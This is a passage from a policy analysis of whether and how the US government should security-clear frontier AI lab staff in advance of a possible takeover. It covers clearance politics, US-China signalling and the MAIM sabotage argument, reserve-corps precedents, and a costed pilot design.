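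The order did little direct damage to SentinelOne. According to CRN's *Trump Revokes Security Clearance For Former CISA Director Chris Krebs*, the company said that fewer than 10 of its employees held clearances and that it expected no material effect on its business. It promised to cooperate with the review and called the White House a crucial collaborator. Krebs resigned from the company about a week after the order.

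The order may have had more effect on other companies, since Reuters found that the cybersecurity industry went mostly quiet afterwards. Fear of losing clearances could explain some of the silence, but it is unclear how much, because companies seldom comment on a competitor's troubles and many also had government contracts to protect.

An AI lab with 500 cleared researchers would be far more vulnerable to a suspension of clearances than SentinelOne, but only once those researchers depended on classified work. Before a trigger, a suspension would interrupt almost none of their work. Each classified contract the lab signed would give officials more power over it, and they would have the most after a takeover. A suspension could harm individual researchers sooner, because they would have to report it on any later Standard Form 86.

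Legal protections for people who hold or seek clearances are uneven. Under Clinton's 1995 order, people found ineligible normally get a written explanation and a chance to appeal, but a suspension takes effect before either. Courts have traditionally left the merits of clearance decisions to the executive. In 2025, however, federal judges struck down Trump's orders against four law firms. Those orders had included clearance suspensions, and the government appealed the rulings.

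Officials already have blunter ways to punish an AI company than suspending its employees' clearances. In February 2026 Anthropic insisted that the Pentagon not use its Claude models to govern autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance of Americans. Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", which essentially barred it from federal contracts, according to Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. The dispute is in court, and many agencies still use Claude. Clearances would let officials be more selective, for example by suspending one outspoken researcher's clearance and leaving her employer's contract alone.

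That power would be most dangerous inside a secret project, where staff may be the only people who know that a model is unsafe. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* recommends a channel for technical staff to dispute safety decisions, with a surrogate to speak for those who want to stay anonymous. Few staff would use it if the officials they criticized could suspend their clearances. It would help to prohibit suspending a whole company's clearances at once and to have career adjudicators decide individual cases, though a president could repeal either rule.

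### When preparation keeps the choice open

Supporters of early vetting can reply that it commits nobody to anything. Once staff are cleared, a government can take over the labs or leave them alone, but without cleared staff it may have only bad choices in a crisis. This applies Nevo's argument for optionality to people. *Safety Features* uses the same term in arguing that the leaders of a state project should remain free to abandon rapid AGI development if they learn that it cannot be done safely. The option to take over the labs is worth having only if the government remains free not to use it, and after early vetting that freedom depends on three conditions.

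Early vetting must be reversible. The government can let clearances lapse and close an office, but it cannot make leaked information secret again. In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers, whom American officials linked to China, had stolen background investigation records on about 21.5 million people. A file listing a researcher's debts and foreign relatives would still be useful to a spy years after the government dropped the scheme, which is a reason to collect few such files.

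Vetting must also be useful without a takeover. It is useful to clear a lab's security chief so that officials can warn him about threats, or an engineer who will discuss the results of classified tests, but not a researcher whose clearance is solely for a project that may never exist. If a thousand clearances of that last kind were about to expire unused, the officials who had paid for them would be tempted to find a use for them.

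Finally, the officials who run the vetting should not also decide whether to take over the labs. This condition would be hard to meet at present, because Jay Clayton both sets clearance policy and chairs the Super Intelligence Force. If the force also ran a pre-clearing scheme, the same people would be preparing for one federal role in AI while they were still supposed to be working out what that role should be.

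Adam Thierer would probably object even if all three conditions held. In his R Street Institute commentary, he opposes both "hard" nationalization, meaning outright ownership, and "soft" forms such as equity stakes and profit-sharing. He sees markets as a process of discovery in which competing firms find out which ideas work. Officials who co-owned AI systems would instead have to decide which firms deserved support and which technical solutions to develop. He would rather address the risks through taxes or regulations that apply to everyone. Thierer objects to ownership, not background checks, but a government that sponsors clearances at only some labs is also deciding which firms to support.

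Even opponents of a government takeover have a reason to want staff vetted properly beforehand if a takeover might happen anyway. *Safety Features* takes no position on whether centralization is desirable, but warns that a centralized project without enough caution and security could damage national security more than leaving AI in private hands.

The two cases conflict only if vetting staff in advance makes a takeover more likely. If it does, Thierer has good reason to want takeovers to stay difficult, because the difficulty gives Congress, the courts and the companies time to object. Otherwise, he loses little if the government clears some people in case a takeover happens despite his objections. A small scheme would probably have only a slight effect, but there is little evidence, because no government appears to have cleared a private industry's staff in advance and then had to decide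 whether to seize the industry.

### The security dilemma

A security dilemma arises when one state acts to protect itself and a rival cannot tell whether that state is preparing to attack. The rival responds with preparations of its own, which the first state takes as proof of hostility, and both end up less safe. The political scientist John Herz named the problem in 1950. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that it is worst when attack has the advantage over defense and preparations for attack and defense look alike.

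Vetting frontier AI staff may alarm rivals for two reasons. Many people in the field expect that the first country to build superintelligence could dominate the others, which gives each country a reason to move first. Rivals would also struggle to tell why the staff were being vetted, because checks that protect model weights from theft could equally prepare a workforce to build a stronger model in secret. If Chinese planners assumed the worst, they might speed up their own program. American officials could then cite that program as a reason to take over the labs, and vetting would have helped cause the takeover it was meant to prepare for.

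### What a rival could see

How Beijing reacted would depend first on what it noticed. The government could not hide the vetting of hundreds of researchers for long.

| Sign | How visible it is | What a rival might infer |
|---|---|---|
| Presidential directives | Public, apart from classified annexes | How much officials want to protect or control AI |
| Job advertisements | Public | Fear of spies, if the jobs are in counter-intelligence; secret work, if research posts require a clearance |
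| Budgets and vetting statistics | Public, but in totals too large to show a few thousand cases | Little |
| Interviews with neighbors and former colleagues | Hard to conceal | Which people the government wants to clear |
| Departures and transfers of foreign staff | Visible to colleagues and on professional networking sites | Whether the core research is closing to non-citizens |

Labs employ many Chinese nationals, who would notice if their American colleagues received invitations to be vetted and they did not. Many of those Americans have also lived or studied abroad, so investigators would have to make inquiries there. Announcing the scheme would be safer than trying to keep it quiet, because if a rival found out, the secrecy would look like further evidence of a hidden project.

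Much stronger signals are already public. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in *Safety Features*). It also recommended long-term government contracts for leading AI, cloud and data center companies. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 described the United States as "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, as Klare notes. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a program to use AI for scientific research at the Energy Department's laboratories, and compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project.

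A loud signal isn't always informative, however. The commission can only advise, and Congress has not acted on its call. A rival's analyst should ask how much more likely each sign would be if a secret project were coming than if it were not. In the language of odds,

new odds = old odds × (chance of the sign if a project is coming ÷ chance of the sign if it is not).

Suppose the analyst initially sees a 20 percent chance (odds of 1 to 4) that the United States is preparing a secret project. The ratios in this table are invented, but they show how the details of a vetting scheme could change that estimate.

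| What the analyst sees | Ratio | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Labs check everyone who can copy model weights, including foreigners | 1.2 | 23% |
| An advisory commission calls for a Manhattan Project for AGI | 1.5 | 27% |
| The government clears citizens who are hard to replace, whether or not they can copy weights | 3 | 43% |
| Congress funds a Manhattan Project for AGI | 50 | 93% |

Checking people who can copy weights reveals little about the government's plans, because any sensible lab would do it to prevent theft. Preventing theft is a much less plausible reason for clearing researchers who never touch the weights but without whom a project would stall. On these figures, the analyst would learn more from a quiet government decision about whom to clear than from a commission's public demand.

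### Whether a state project would provoke sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) contains the most developed argument that a state project would provoke rivals. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI and is now Meta's chief AI officer. The center defines superintelligence as AI that surpasses humans in nearly every domain in its summary of the paper, *AI Safety Newsletter #49*.

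Hendrycks and colleagues consider a country that is falling behind in AI. A rival that builds superintelligence could use it to dominate everyone else, or could lose control of it and put everyone in danger. Either outcome threatens the weaker country's survival, so its leaders have strong reasons to stop the project before it succeeds. They also have the means, since frontier AI depends on large data centers and power supplies that are hard to hide or defend. The paper concludes that rivals would sabotage any state's aggressive bid for dominance in AI. It calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. On this reasoning, an American Manhattan Project would be more likely to provoke an attack than to secure a lasting lead. In an interview with Lawfare, Hendrycks also doubted that racing ahead would be a robust strategy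 when neither country can assume it will have a substantial lead.

In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz accepts the paper's starting point, that the imminent arrival of superintelligence would threaten the power of everyone who was not building it. A forum post, *superintelligence strategy a pragmatic path to doom*, objects to the paper calling MAIM the "default" regime. It argues that the paper's list of tactics, which runs from espionage and blackmail to attacks on power plants, sounds like a "Hot War". It also criticizes the paper for dismissing a negotiated halt to AI development as "aspirational, but not a viable plan". Hendrycks and colleagues reply to such criticism that they are describing how states would behave, not recommending it. That distinction is fair, but former and current industry leaders who describe sabotage as normal may make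 it easier for governments to justify.

A bid for dominance is also harder to identify than a missile launch, because no agreed line separates it from an ordinary training run. Sabotage might fail too, since copies of a model's weights can survive the destruction of a data center. Supporters of a state project, such as Aschenbrenner, would add that poorly guarded private labs are already easy targets for Chinese spies.

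If MAIM is roughly right, vetting by itself is a minor provocation, and no government is likely to attack a data center over it. But vetting could make a rival more suspicious by reducing what it knows. A rival that can see into American labs can reassure itself that nothing drastic is about to happen, and may also think it could disrupt a project if necessary. Good vetting would remove some of its informants, as intended, but this might leave the rival more inclined to assume the worst. The same is true of every effective security measure at the labs, so it is hardly a reason to leave the weights unguarded.

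### China's controls on its own researchers

China already goes further than background checks. For years it has restricted travel by prominent academics, nuclear scientists and executives of state companies. In March 2025 it reportedly advised AI executives to avoid visiting the United States, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*. By May 2026 important AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval for any trip abroad. The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* reports that officials choose people for their importance to the country, not just their seniority or employer.

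On 15 September 2026 China imposed wider rules that allow exit bans on people who endanger its "industrial or technological security" (AFP, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026). Later that month, news outlets reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed permission to leave the country, even for short trips. Sources in The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026) said officials had already notified several people and planned to add more.

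Most of these details come from unnamed sources, and the ministry responsible did not comment, so the number of researchers affected is unknown. Still, the reports suggest that Beijing keeps something like the list of essential people that pre-clearing would require, so a similar list in Washington would hardly surprise its officials.

The reports on China's travel limits also give a rough idea of how outsiders interpret such controls. They describe China's aim as protecting its technology and catching up with the United States, and they mention fears of losing talent after Meta bought Manus, an AI company founded in China, for $2 billion. Beijing later ordered Meta to unwind the purchase. The reports do not treat the limits as proof of a secret project. Chinese analysts may be equally calm about American vetting, although intelligence agencies tend to be more suspicious than journalists.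 The limits also became public within months despite China's tight control of information, which is another reason to doubt that an American scheme could stay secret.

China's measures should not be a model for the United States. The Straits Times notes that they could make it harder for Chinese companies to recruit and keep talent, and that engineers with global ambitions may have to either stay home or leave earlier in their careers. Some of those engineers might have gone to American labs. Favoring staff who could hold clearances would make those labs less attractive to the people China is trying to keep.

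### What the US–China talks change

Since late September 2026, the US and Chinese governments have had a better way to explain themselves to each other. After Xi Jinping visited the White House, they announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting serious incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official statements, which are almost identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the next meeting would take place by November.

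VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the September results might be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow. He thought talks could still help each government understand the risks and build some confidence. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said each country would first need to make its own companies report incidents, and the two would then need to agree on which were serious enough to share. He expected the channel to need dedicated technical staff, and thought its survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

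On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). When the presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for more coordination on AI safety and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Bessent announced that both leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). However, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control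 of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

The United States and China also came into new conflict that month. On 16 November the Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centers abroad. China threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. In the interview about military AI, Bessent said American labs had to keep their technological lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models.

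Clearing a few dozen people for existing classified work would add very little to Chinese suspicion, because clearances, unlike chip controls, do not directly limit what China can build. Clearing thousands of researchers would add more, especially if it began just before a summit or alongside a new secrecy law. A few clearances might even help the talks. If the incident channel needs technical staff, some will probably have to understand unreleased models and know which details are too sensitive to share with China, and people from the labs would be natural candidates.

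### Whether anyone would believe the theft explanation

The government could plausibly present early vetting as protection against theft. AFP reports that the United States and China have each accused the other in recent months of stealing AI capabilities, and the arrest of an OpenAI engineer in October has given American officials another reason to check lab staff. But Chinese officials would also take that explanation as an accusation. In the autumn, after reports that American security services suspected an associate of Nvidia's chief executive of being a Chinese intelligence asset, China's foreign ministry called the claims "groundless" and "a smear".

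Chinese officials would judge the scheme by whom it covered. If the government announced a program against theft but cleared mainly citizens with rare skills and left out foreigners who can copy model weights, colleagues of the people vetted and Chinese officials would soon notice the mismatch.

A truthful announcement could help if it gave details that others can check. The government could publish the number of people it clears and the kinds of work they do, set an end date, and keep checks against spies separate from preparation for a state project. It could explain the same limits through the new dialogue. China could compare these assurances with job advertisements, staff movements and new construction.

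If the government falsely announced that vetting was only meant to prevent theft, and a rival discovered the project it was hiding, the rival would have reason to doubt every later claim that a security measure at the labs was purely defensive.

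## Which form of preparation to choose and how to test it

A government that wants cleared AI staff in an emergency could prepare in several ways. It could wait but arrange to clear people quickly, ask volunteers to keep completed forms ready, vet people without granting clearances, clear a small core who already do classified work, or clear most technical staff, which could mean investigating thousands of researchers. The last option would save the most time after a takeover or secrecy order, but it would be the most expensive, the easiest for rivals to notice and the hardest to undo.

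### Five options compared

The times below assume the contractor average of 243 days for a first Top Secret clearance, and the costs assume $10,000 per clearance.

| Option | Time saved per person | Cost before a trigger | Lawful now? | Reversible? | Visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait, with fast capacity | Most of the wait, for people with simple backgrounds | Planning, and perhaps some spare staff | Yes | Easily | Low |
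| Completed forms | Up to 20 days, plus the time to fill them in | About one working day each, including updates | Yes, if voluntary | Easily, if employees keep the forms | Moderate, because staff will talk |
| Vetting without clearances | About 117 days if the government investigates, none if the company does | Up to about $9,500 each | Company checks, yes; government ones, only for some jobs | Partly, because the government keeps its files | Moderate to high |
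| Clearing a small core | About 243 days | $10,000 each, for perhaps 10 to 30 people per lab | Yes | Mostly, since unused eligibility lapses | Low |
| Clearing most technical staff | About 243 days, for those who pass | $20 million for 2,000 people, plus any departures | No, without a new executive order | With difficulty | High |

Waiting for the trigger before vetting staff makes sense if the government would accept interim clearances, or if preparing a secure site would take longer than clearing the staff. Being ready to vet them quickly would mostly require agreements made in advance. An agency would promise to sponsor the staff, set aside money for their investigations, and decide which secrets people with interim clearances may see. DCSA charges $499 extra for priority handling of a Top Secret case, so rushing 2,000 cases would cost about $1 million, which the government would pay only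 if the trigger came. LawAI recommends an expedited path of this kind for AI experts, with money for more investigators and greater use of interim clearances.

Urgency does not always shorten the wait for clearances, however. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency has waived its own hiring limits to replace the third of its staff that it has lost, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*. The waiver lets it make more offers but does not speed up clearances for the roughly 250 recruits who were already waiting for them in September. Spare capacity is also easy to cut from the budget in a year without an emergency.

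Completed forms suit a planner who thinks sudden secrecy is unlikely but wants some protection against it. They would help little if adjudication remained the slowest stage, as it is now.

Vetting without clearances suits someone who worries more about spies than about a takeover. A company can run its own checks without an agency's help, but only a government investigation produces a file that an adjudicator can use. Stopping after the investigation would save only the roughly $350 that adjudication adds, so the reason to stop there would be that the rules do not yet allow a clearance.

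The small core is worth clearing whatever one thinks of nationalization, because its members have classified work to do today. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes an arrangement between the NSA and Anthropic in which cleared AI specialists help evaluate and harden commercial models for national security use. But clearing them would not keep a training run going after a takeover, because few of them design training runs.

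Clearing most technical staff is worthwhile only if five assumptions all hold. The chance of sudden secrecy must exceed the break-even level, officials must refuse interim clearances for the work, and an approved site must be ready. Very few staff can quit over the vetting. The president must also relax the rule that agencies clear only people who already need access. A planner who accepts all five should prefer the broad scheme. One who doubts any of them would do better to clear the core staff, build the capacity to vet others quickly and perhaps collect forms, since a government can do all three together.

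### LawAI's study of crisis hiring

For its November 2025 study, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) interviewed current and former officials, consulted AI security experts outside government, and searched public information on where such experts work. It compared federal hiring rules on whom an agency can hire, how and how quickly it can hire them, who pays them, what work they may do, and who would be excluded because of their financial interests. The study considered only US citizens.

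LawAI was preparing for crises rather than nationalization. It sketched seven scenarios in which experts would serve for days, weeks or perhaps a few months and then return to their employers. In one, an adversary triggers a hidden backdoor in an AI system that helps run the power grid. In another, a military monitoring system raises alert levels because of forged evidence, and the experts have to find out why before the false alarm draws the country into a war.

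Three hiring routes looked most promising, and each has a serious drawback for AI companies.

| Route | Open to company staff? | Who pays | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act | No | The government, the lending organization or both | Excludes for-profit companies |
| Expert or consultant appointment | Yes | The government, unless the person waives pay | Bars them from doing regular employees' work |
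| Schedule A, a set of exceptions to competitive hiring | Usually | The government | Pays on the federal scale |

The four wider barriers were clearances, conflicts of interest, a shortage of federal hiring staff who understand AI, and employers' reluctance to lend people when they need them most. Experts told LawAI that interim clearances can save several months, but that some agencies restrict people who hold them so heavily that they can do little useful work. Agencies also differ on past drug use. Some tolerate almost none, while others ignore use from several years ago. Even after an expert is hired and cleared, an agency normally takes a few weeks to issue a building pass, a computer and access to its files.

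These findings come largely from official guidance and practitioners' experience, so they are better evidence of which steps cause trouble than of how long each one takes. LawAI also could not count the available experts. Interviewees said even the government has no complete database of cleared AI security specialists, and companies are reluctant to describe their own expertise.

Its most ambitious recommendation is a National AI Reserve Corps, a pool of cleared experts who would keep their ordinary jobs until a crisis. An agency would start the clearance process as soon as it decided to hire someone. Members would train together, perhaps twice a year, and have job protections like those of military reservists. LawAI suggested four possible homes for the corps, including the Department of Homeland Security. But some researchers at frontier companies said they would be less likely to join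 a program run by that department, because of its work and its reputation for bureaucracy.

The reserve corps would be a poor way to staff a nationalized lab. Its members would be special government employees, who face looser conflict-of-interest rules but are meant to serve no more than 130 days a year. A full-time post requires about 250 working days a year, so the government would need about 385 reservists to fill 200 posts. A reserve also takes experts out of the labs, whereas a state project built on those labs would need them to stay, so planners who list the same researcher for both would be counting her twice.

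### The Strategic Reserve

The government has begun to create a reserve of its own. In section 5(b) of NSPM-11, Trump gave the director of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) 120 days to "initiate efforts to establish" an AI National Security Strategic Reserve, in coordination with the secretary of homeland security. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes the reserve's members as "top non-governmental experts". NSPM-11 sets no size, budget or clearance rules for the reserve, and no trigger more precise than "as needed".

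On 1 December 2026 OPM briefly published a draft recruitment site for the reserve, and The Washington Sun obtained screenshots. *Trump team accidentally leaks website for DOGE style AI emergency* (Wolfram, 2026) recounts the newspaper's report. OPM was looking for technology workers who would keep their day jobs, advise the Defense Department in emergencies and probably become special government employees. It was still working with ethics officials on conflict-of-interest rules. A spokesperson said that staff had published the draft in error, but that it did reflect Trump's order. OPM does not appear to have published a final version by early December.

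Wolfram, who notes that he may have used AI to prepare his article, writes that applicants must be US citizens with security clearances, but he doesn't make clear whether they need the clearances before applying. If they do, OPM would only be listing people whom other agencies have cleared, and most lab researchers could not join. If they can get clearances after OPM accepts them, the reserve would be a small official form of pre-clearing, and OPM would have to show that each member needs access.

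Officials also said that volunteers would never advise on matters tied to their own employers. That is a sensible rule against self-dealing, but in many crises it would exclude the people who know most. If an OpenAI model started attacking hospital networks, OpenAI's engineers would understand the model best but could not help as reservists. Engineers from rival companies could help, but they would have to look inside a competitor's system. OpenAI might do better to send its own cleared testers as contractors because, as LawAI notes, the conflict rules for federal employees do not apply to contractors' staff in the same way.

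Unpaid service does not remove the problem, because many researchers own shares in their employers and would not sell them for a few weeks of government work. Dan Meyer, a lawyer at Tully Rinckey, said of such arrangements, "It has been tried, and it has been difficult."

OPM's recent record is another reason for caution. In December 2025 it launched the Tech Force, which places early-career engineers in agencies for two years, with a goal of 1,000 in the first group. FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* reports that OPM had hired about 200 people by May but brought only 10 on board. By November about 500 were at work. If OPM took as long to bring reservists on board, most crises would be over before the reservists started work, so it would have to finish their paperwork in advance.

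### What happened to earlier reserves

The Strategic Reserve concept is seventy years old, although a Small Wars Journal article calls it "novel and untested." During the Second World War, business executives went to Washington to help run war production. In 1955 Congress authorized a National Defense Executive Reserve to train people for such posts before the next emergency, and President Eisenhower set it up the following year. The article also warns of clearance delays, disputes over intellectual property and competition from private-sector pay, which are real obstacles.

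By the early 1980s the executive reserve was in poor condition. GAO's *National Defense Executive Reserve Program* (1983) reports on an audit of its membership, recruitment, training, assignments, funding and database. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which ran the program, had put new emphasis on reviving it but had only recently made significant progress. In 1982 FEMA updated the regulations, issued new identity cards and began work on training.

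After 25 years, the government was still working on the reserve's basic administration. The most likely explanation is neglect. The country had not mobilized industry on a wartime scale since the Korean War, so agencies lost little by letting the reserve decline, and members had few duties to keep them interested. A 2012 executive order still provides for the reserve, but agencies seem to make little use of it. An AI reserve could decline faster, because a researcher's knowledge of current models becomes outdated sooner than an executive's knowledge of running a factory.

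Responding to emergencies regularly does not guarantee readiness either. FEMA sent nearly 15,000 people to disasters in 2017, including on-call reservists. Government Executive (2020) reports that GAO found the agency almost 30 percent below its target workforce, and that its records often listed skills that employees did not have. More than half of the specialist groups it deployed were understaffed.

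Training before a disaster might have exposed some of those gaps. GAO's *FEMA Reservists* reports that the Coast Guard, the Forest Service and the Small Business Administration trained their reservists before deploying them, but the way FEMA funded its disaster program limited its ability to do so. An agency that prepares AI experts should therefore pay for their training from its regular budget, because money that arrives only with a crisis comes too late to test the list beforehand.

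### How to run a pilot

A pilot could combine clearing a small core of staff for existing classified work with helping other volunteers keep completed forms. Both are lawful now. Every lab that does classified testing should be able to take part, so that officials cannot favor one.

1. Define the trigger in writing. The definition should name the event, such as a law that classifies training methods, and the official who decides whether it has happened. That official should not also run the vetting. A government purchase of shares should not count.
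2. Choose roles before people. The sponsoring agency lists the posts that involve classified work. The company lists the functions that a state project would need, and at least one deputy for each.
3. Obtain consent. Someone outside the employee's line of management explains what the form asks, who will see the answers and how a denial could affect later applications. Refusing should not affect her present job, and she can withdraw her form at any time before she submits it.
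4. Keep the files outside the company. The government holds the records of people it investigates. Other volunteers keep their own encrypted forms at home, and the company records only the date of each person's last update. A thief would then find no central collection of debts and foreign relatives.
5. Set an end date. Two years would match the 24-month limit on unused eligibility that LawAI describes. If nobody makes a new public decision to continue, the pilot closes and volunteers delete their forms.
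6. Run an activation drill during the first year.
7. Publish totals for invitations, refusals, clearances, denials, waiting times and costs, leaving out any group so small that colleagues could guess who had failed.

On the day of the drill, the agency announces a simulated trigger, and the company has 24 hours to reach everyone on its list. Volunteers then correct their forms, and an outside checker counts how many forms were wrong. Engineers deliberately break a training run, and deputies try to rescue it without calling the usual expert. The cleared core spends a day at an approved site with material from their real classified work to test whether their passes, accounts and computers function. People without clearances take part only in unclassified exercises.

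The pilot could also test whether prepared forms save time. If five labs each put forward 20 people for classified testing, the agency could choose 50 of the 100 at random and have someone check their forms carefully before they submit them. The other 50 would apply as usual. Suppose the time from invitation to interim clearance has a standard deviation of about 10 days. By the standard sample-size rule, the agency could reliably detect a difference of about 4 × 10 / √50 ≈ 6 days between the groups. If careful preparation saves less than that, there is little reason to collect forms from anyone else.

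### An example with 200 essential staff

Suppose a company has 200 essential staff who perform 20 functions, and 80 of the staff are not citizens. Of the 120 citizens, 20 work on classified tests, so an agency sponsors them for clearances. The company invites the other 100 citizens to prepare forms, and 70 accept.

Over two years, the clearances cost $200,000. The forms cost $140,000 if each volunteer spends one working day, worth $2,000, filling in and updating her form. A one-day drill for all 90 people costs $180,000 in staff time, and an outside evaluator might charge $150,000. The total is $670,000.

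Now suppose Congress classifies the company's work with no grace period and an approved site is ready. With priority handling, 96 of the 120 citizens get interim clearances after 4 weeks, 12 get final clearances after 16 weeks, and 12 fail. A completed form saves each person one week, and an adjudicator who already has a finished investigation needs two weeks. The table shows how much working time the 108 people who pass would lose. Every row except the first assumes fast capacity.

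| Preparation for the 120 citizens | Cost beforehand | Person-weeks lost |
|---|---|---|
| None, with the ordinary 35-week wait | None | 3,780 |
| Fast capacity only | Mostly planning | 576 |
| Forms from all 120 | $240,000 | 468 |
| Finished investigations for all 120 | $1.1 million | 216 |
| Clearances for the core of 20 | $200,000 | 480 |
| The pilot's 20 clearances and 70 forms | $340,000, before the drill and evaluator | 417 |
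| Clearances for all 120 | $1.2 million | 0 |

Fast capacity removes about 85 percent of the loss, even if no one has filled in a form. Clearing all 120 people removes the rest, at about $2,100 for each week saved. Forms cost more than they appear to, about $2,200 for each week saved, because staff have to keep them up to date. However, they are lawful for everyone now and unlikely to make anyone resign. All the savings shrink as people leave or change jobs.

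The result depends heavily on whether officials grant interim clearances. If they refused, fast capacity alone would leave 108 × 16 = 1,728 lost weeks, and clearing everyone would save three times as much as before.

Measuring in person-weeks also hides gaps between functions. If the 20 people with clearances cover only 5 of the 20 functions, nobody could start on the other 15 on the first day. Two functions might depend entirely on the 80 non-citizens, and neither forms nor faster processing would help with those. Finding that out could be the most valuable result of the pilot, because the company could immediately begin training more people.

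### Signs of failure

Records go out of date quickly. If 4 percent of volunteers each month travel abroad, move house or do something else that changes an answer, 39 percent of the forms (1 − 0.96¹²) are out of date after a year, or 27 of the 70 in the example. With quarterly updates, about 8 would be out of date just before each update. If the drill finds many more errors than that, volunteers are not updating their forms, and the company should simplify the process or stop.

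A long list can also hide the absence of key people, as FEMA's skill records did. A scheme with 90 participants has failed if none of them can rescue a training run, so the company should report how many functions have at least two people ready to perform them and treat the number of volunteers as secondary.

Vetting can become a loyalty test, and Trump's order against Krebs's colleagues at SentinelOne makes that a real concern. Warning signs would include questions about an applicant's politics or views on AI policy, inquiries from political appointees about named individuals, and a higher denial rate for people who have criticized the government. An inspector general could compare denial rates without publishing names. But with only a few denials at each company, the comparison would prove little, so a single inquiry from a political appointee about an applicant should be enough to suspend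 the pilot while the inspector general investigates.

Quiet expansion is harder to spot because each step can look reasonable. An agency might add deputies and then their deputies, extend the end date by a year, and let immigration officials consult the files. The founding agreement should cap the number of people and list the permitted uses of their records, and any change should require the same public decision that started the pilot. The published totals would show whether officials were keeping to the agreement. If the number of clearances grows while classified work does not, the company is building the cache of cleared employees that the contractor rules forbid.
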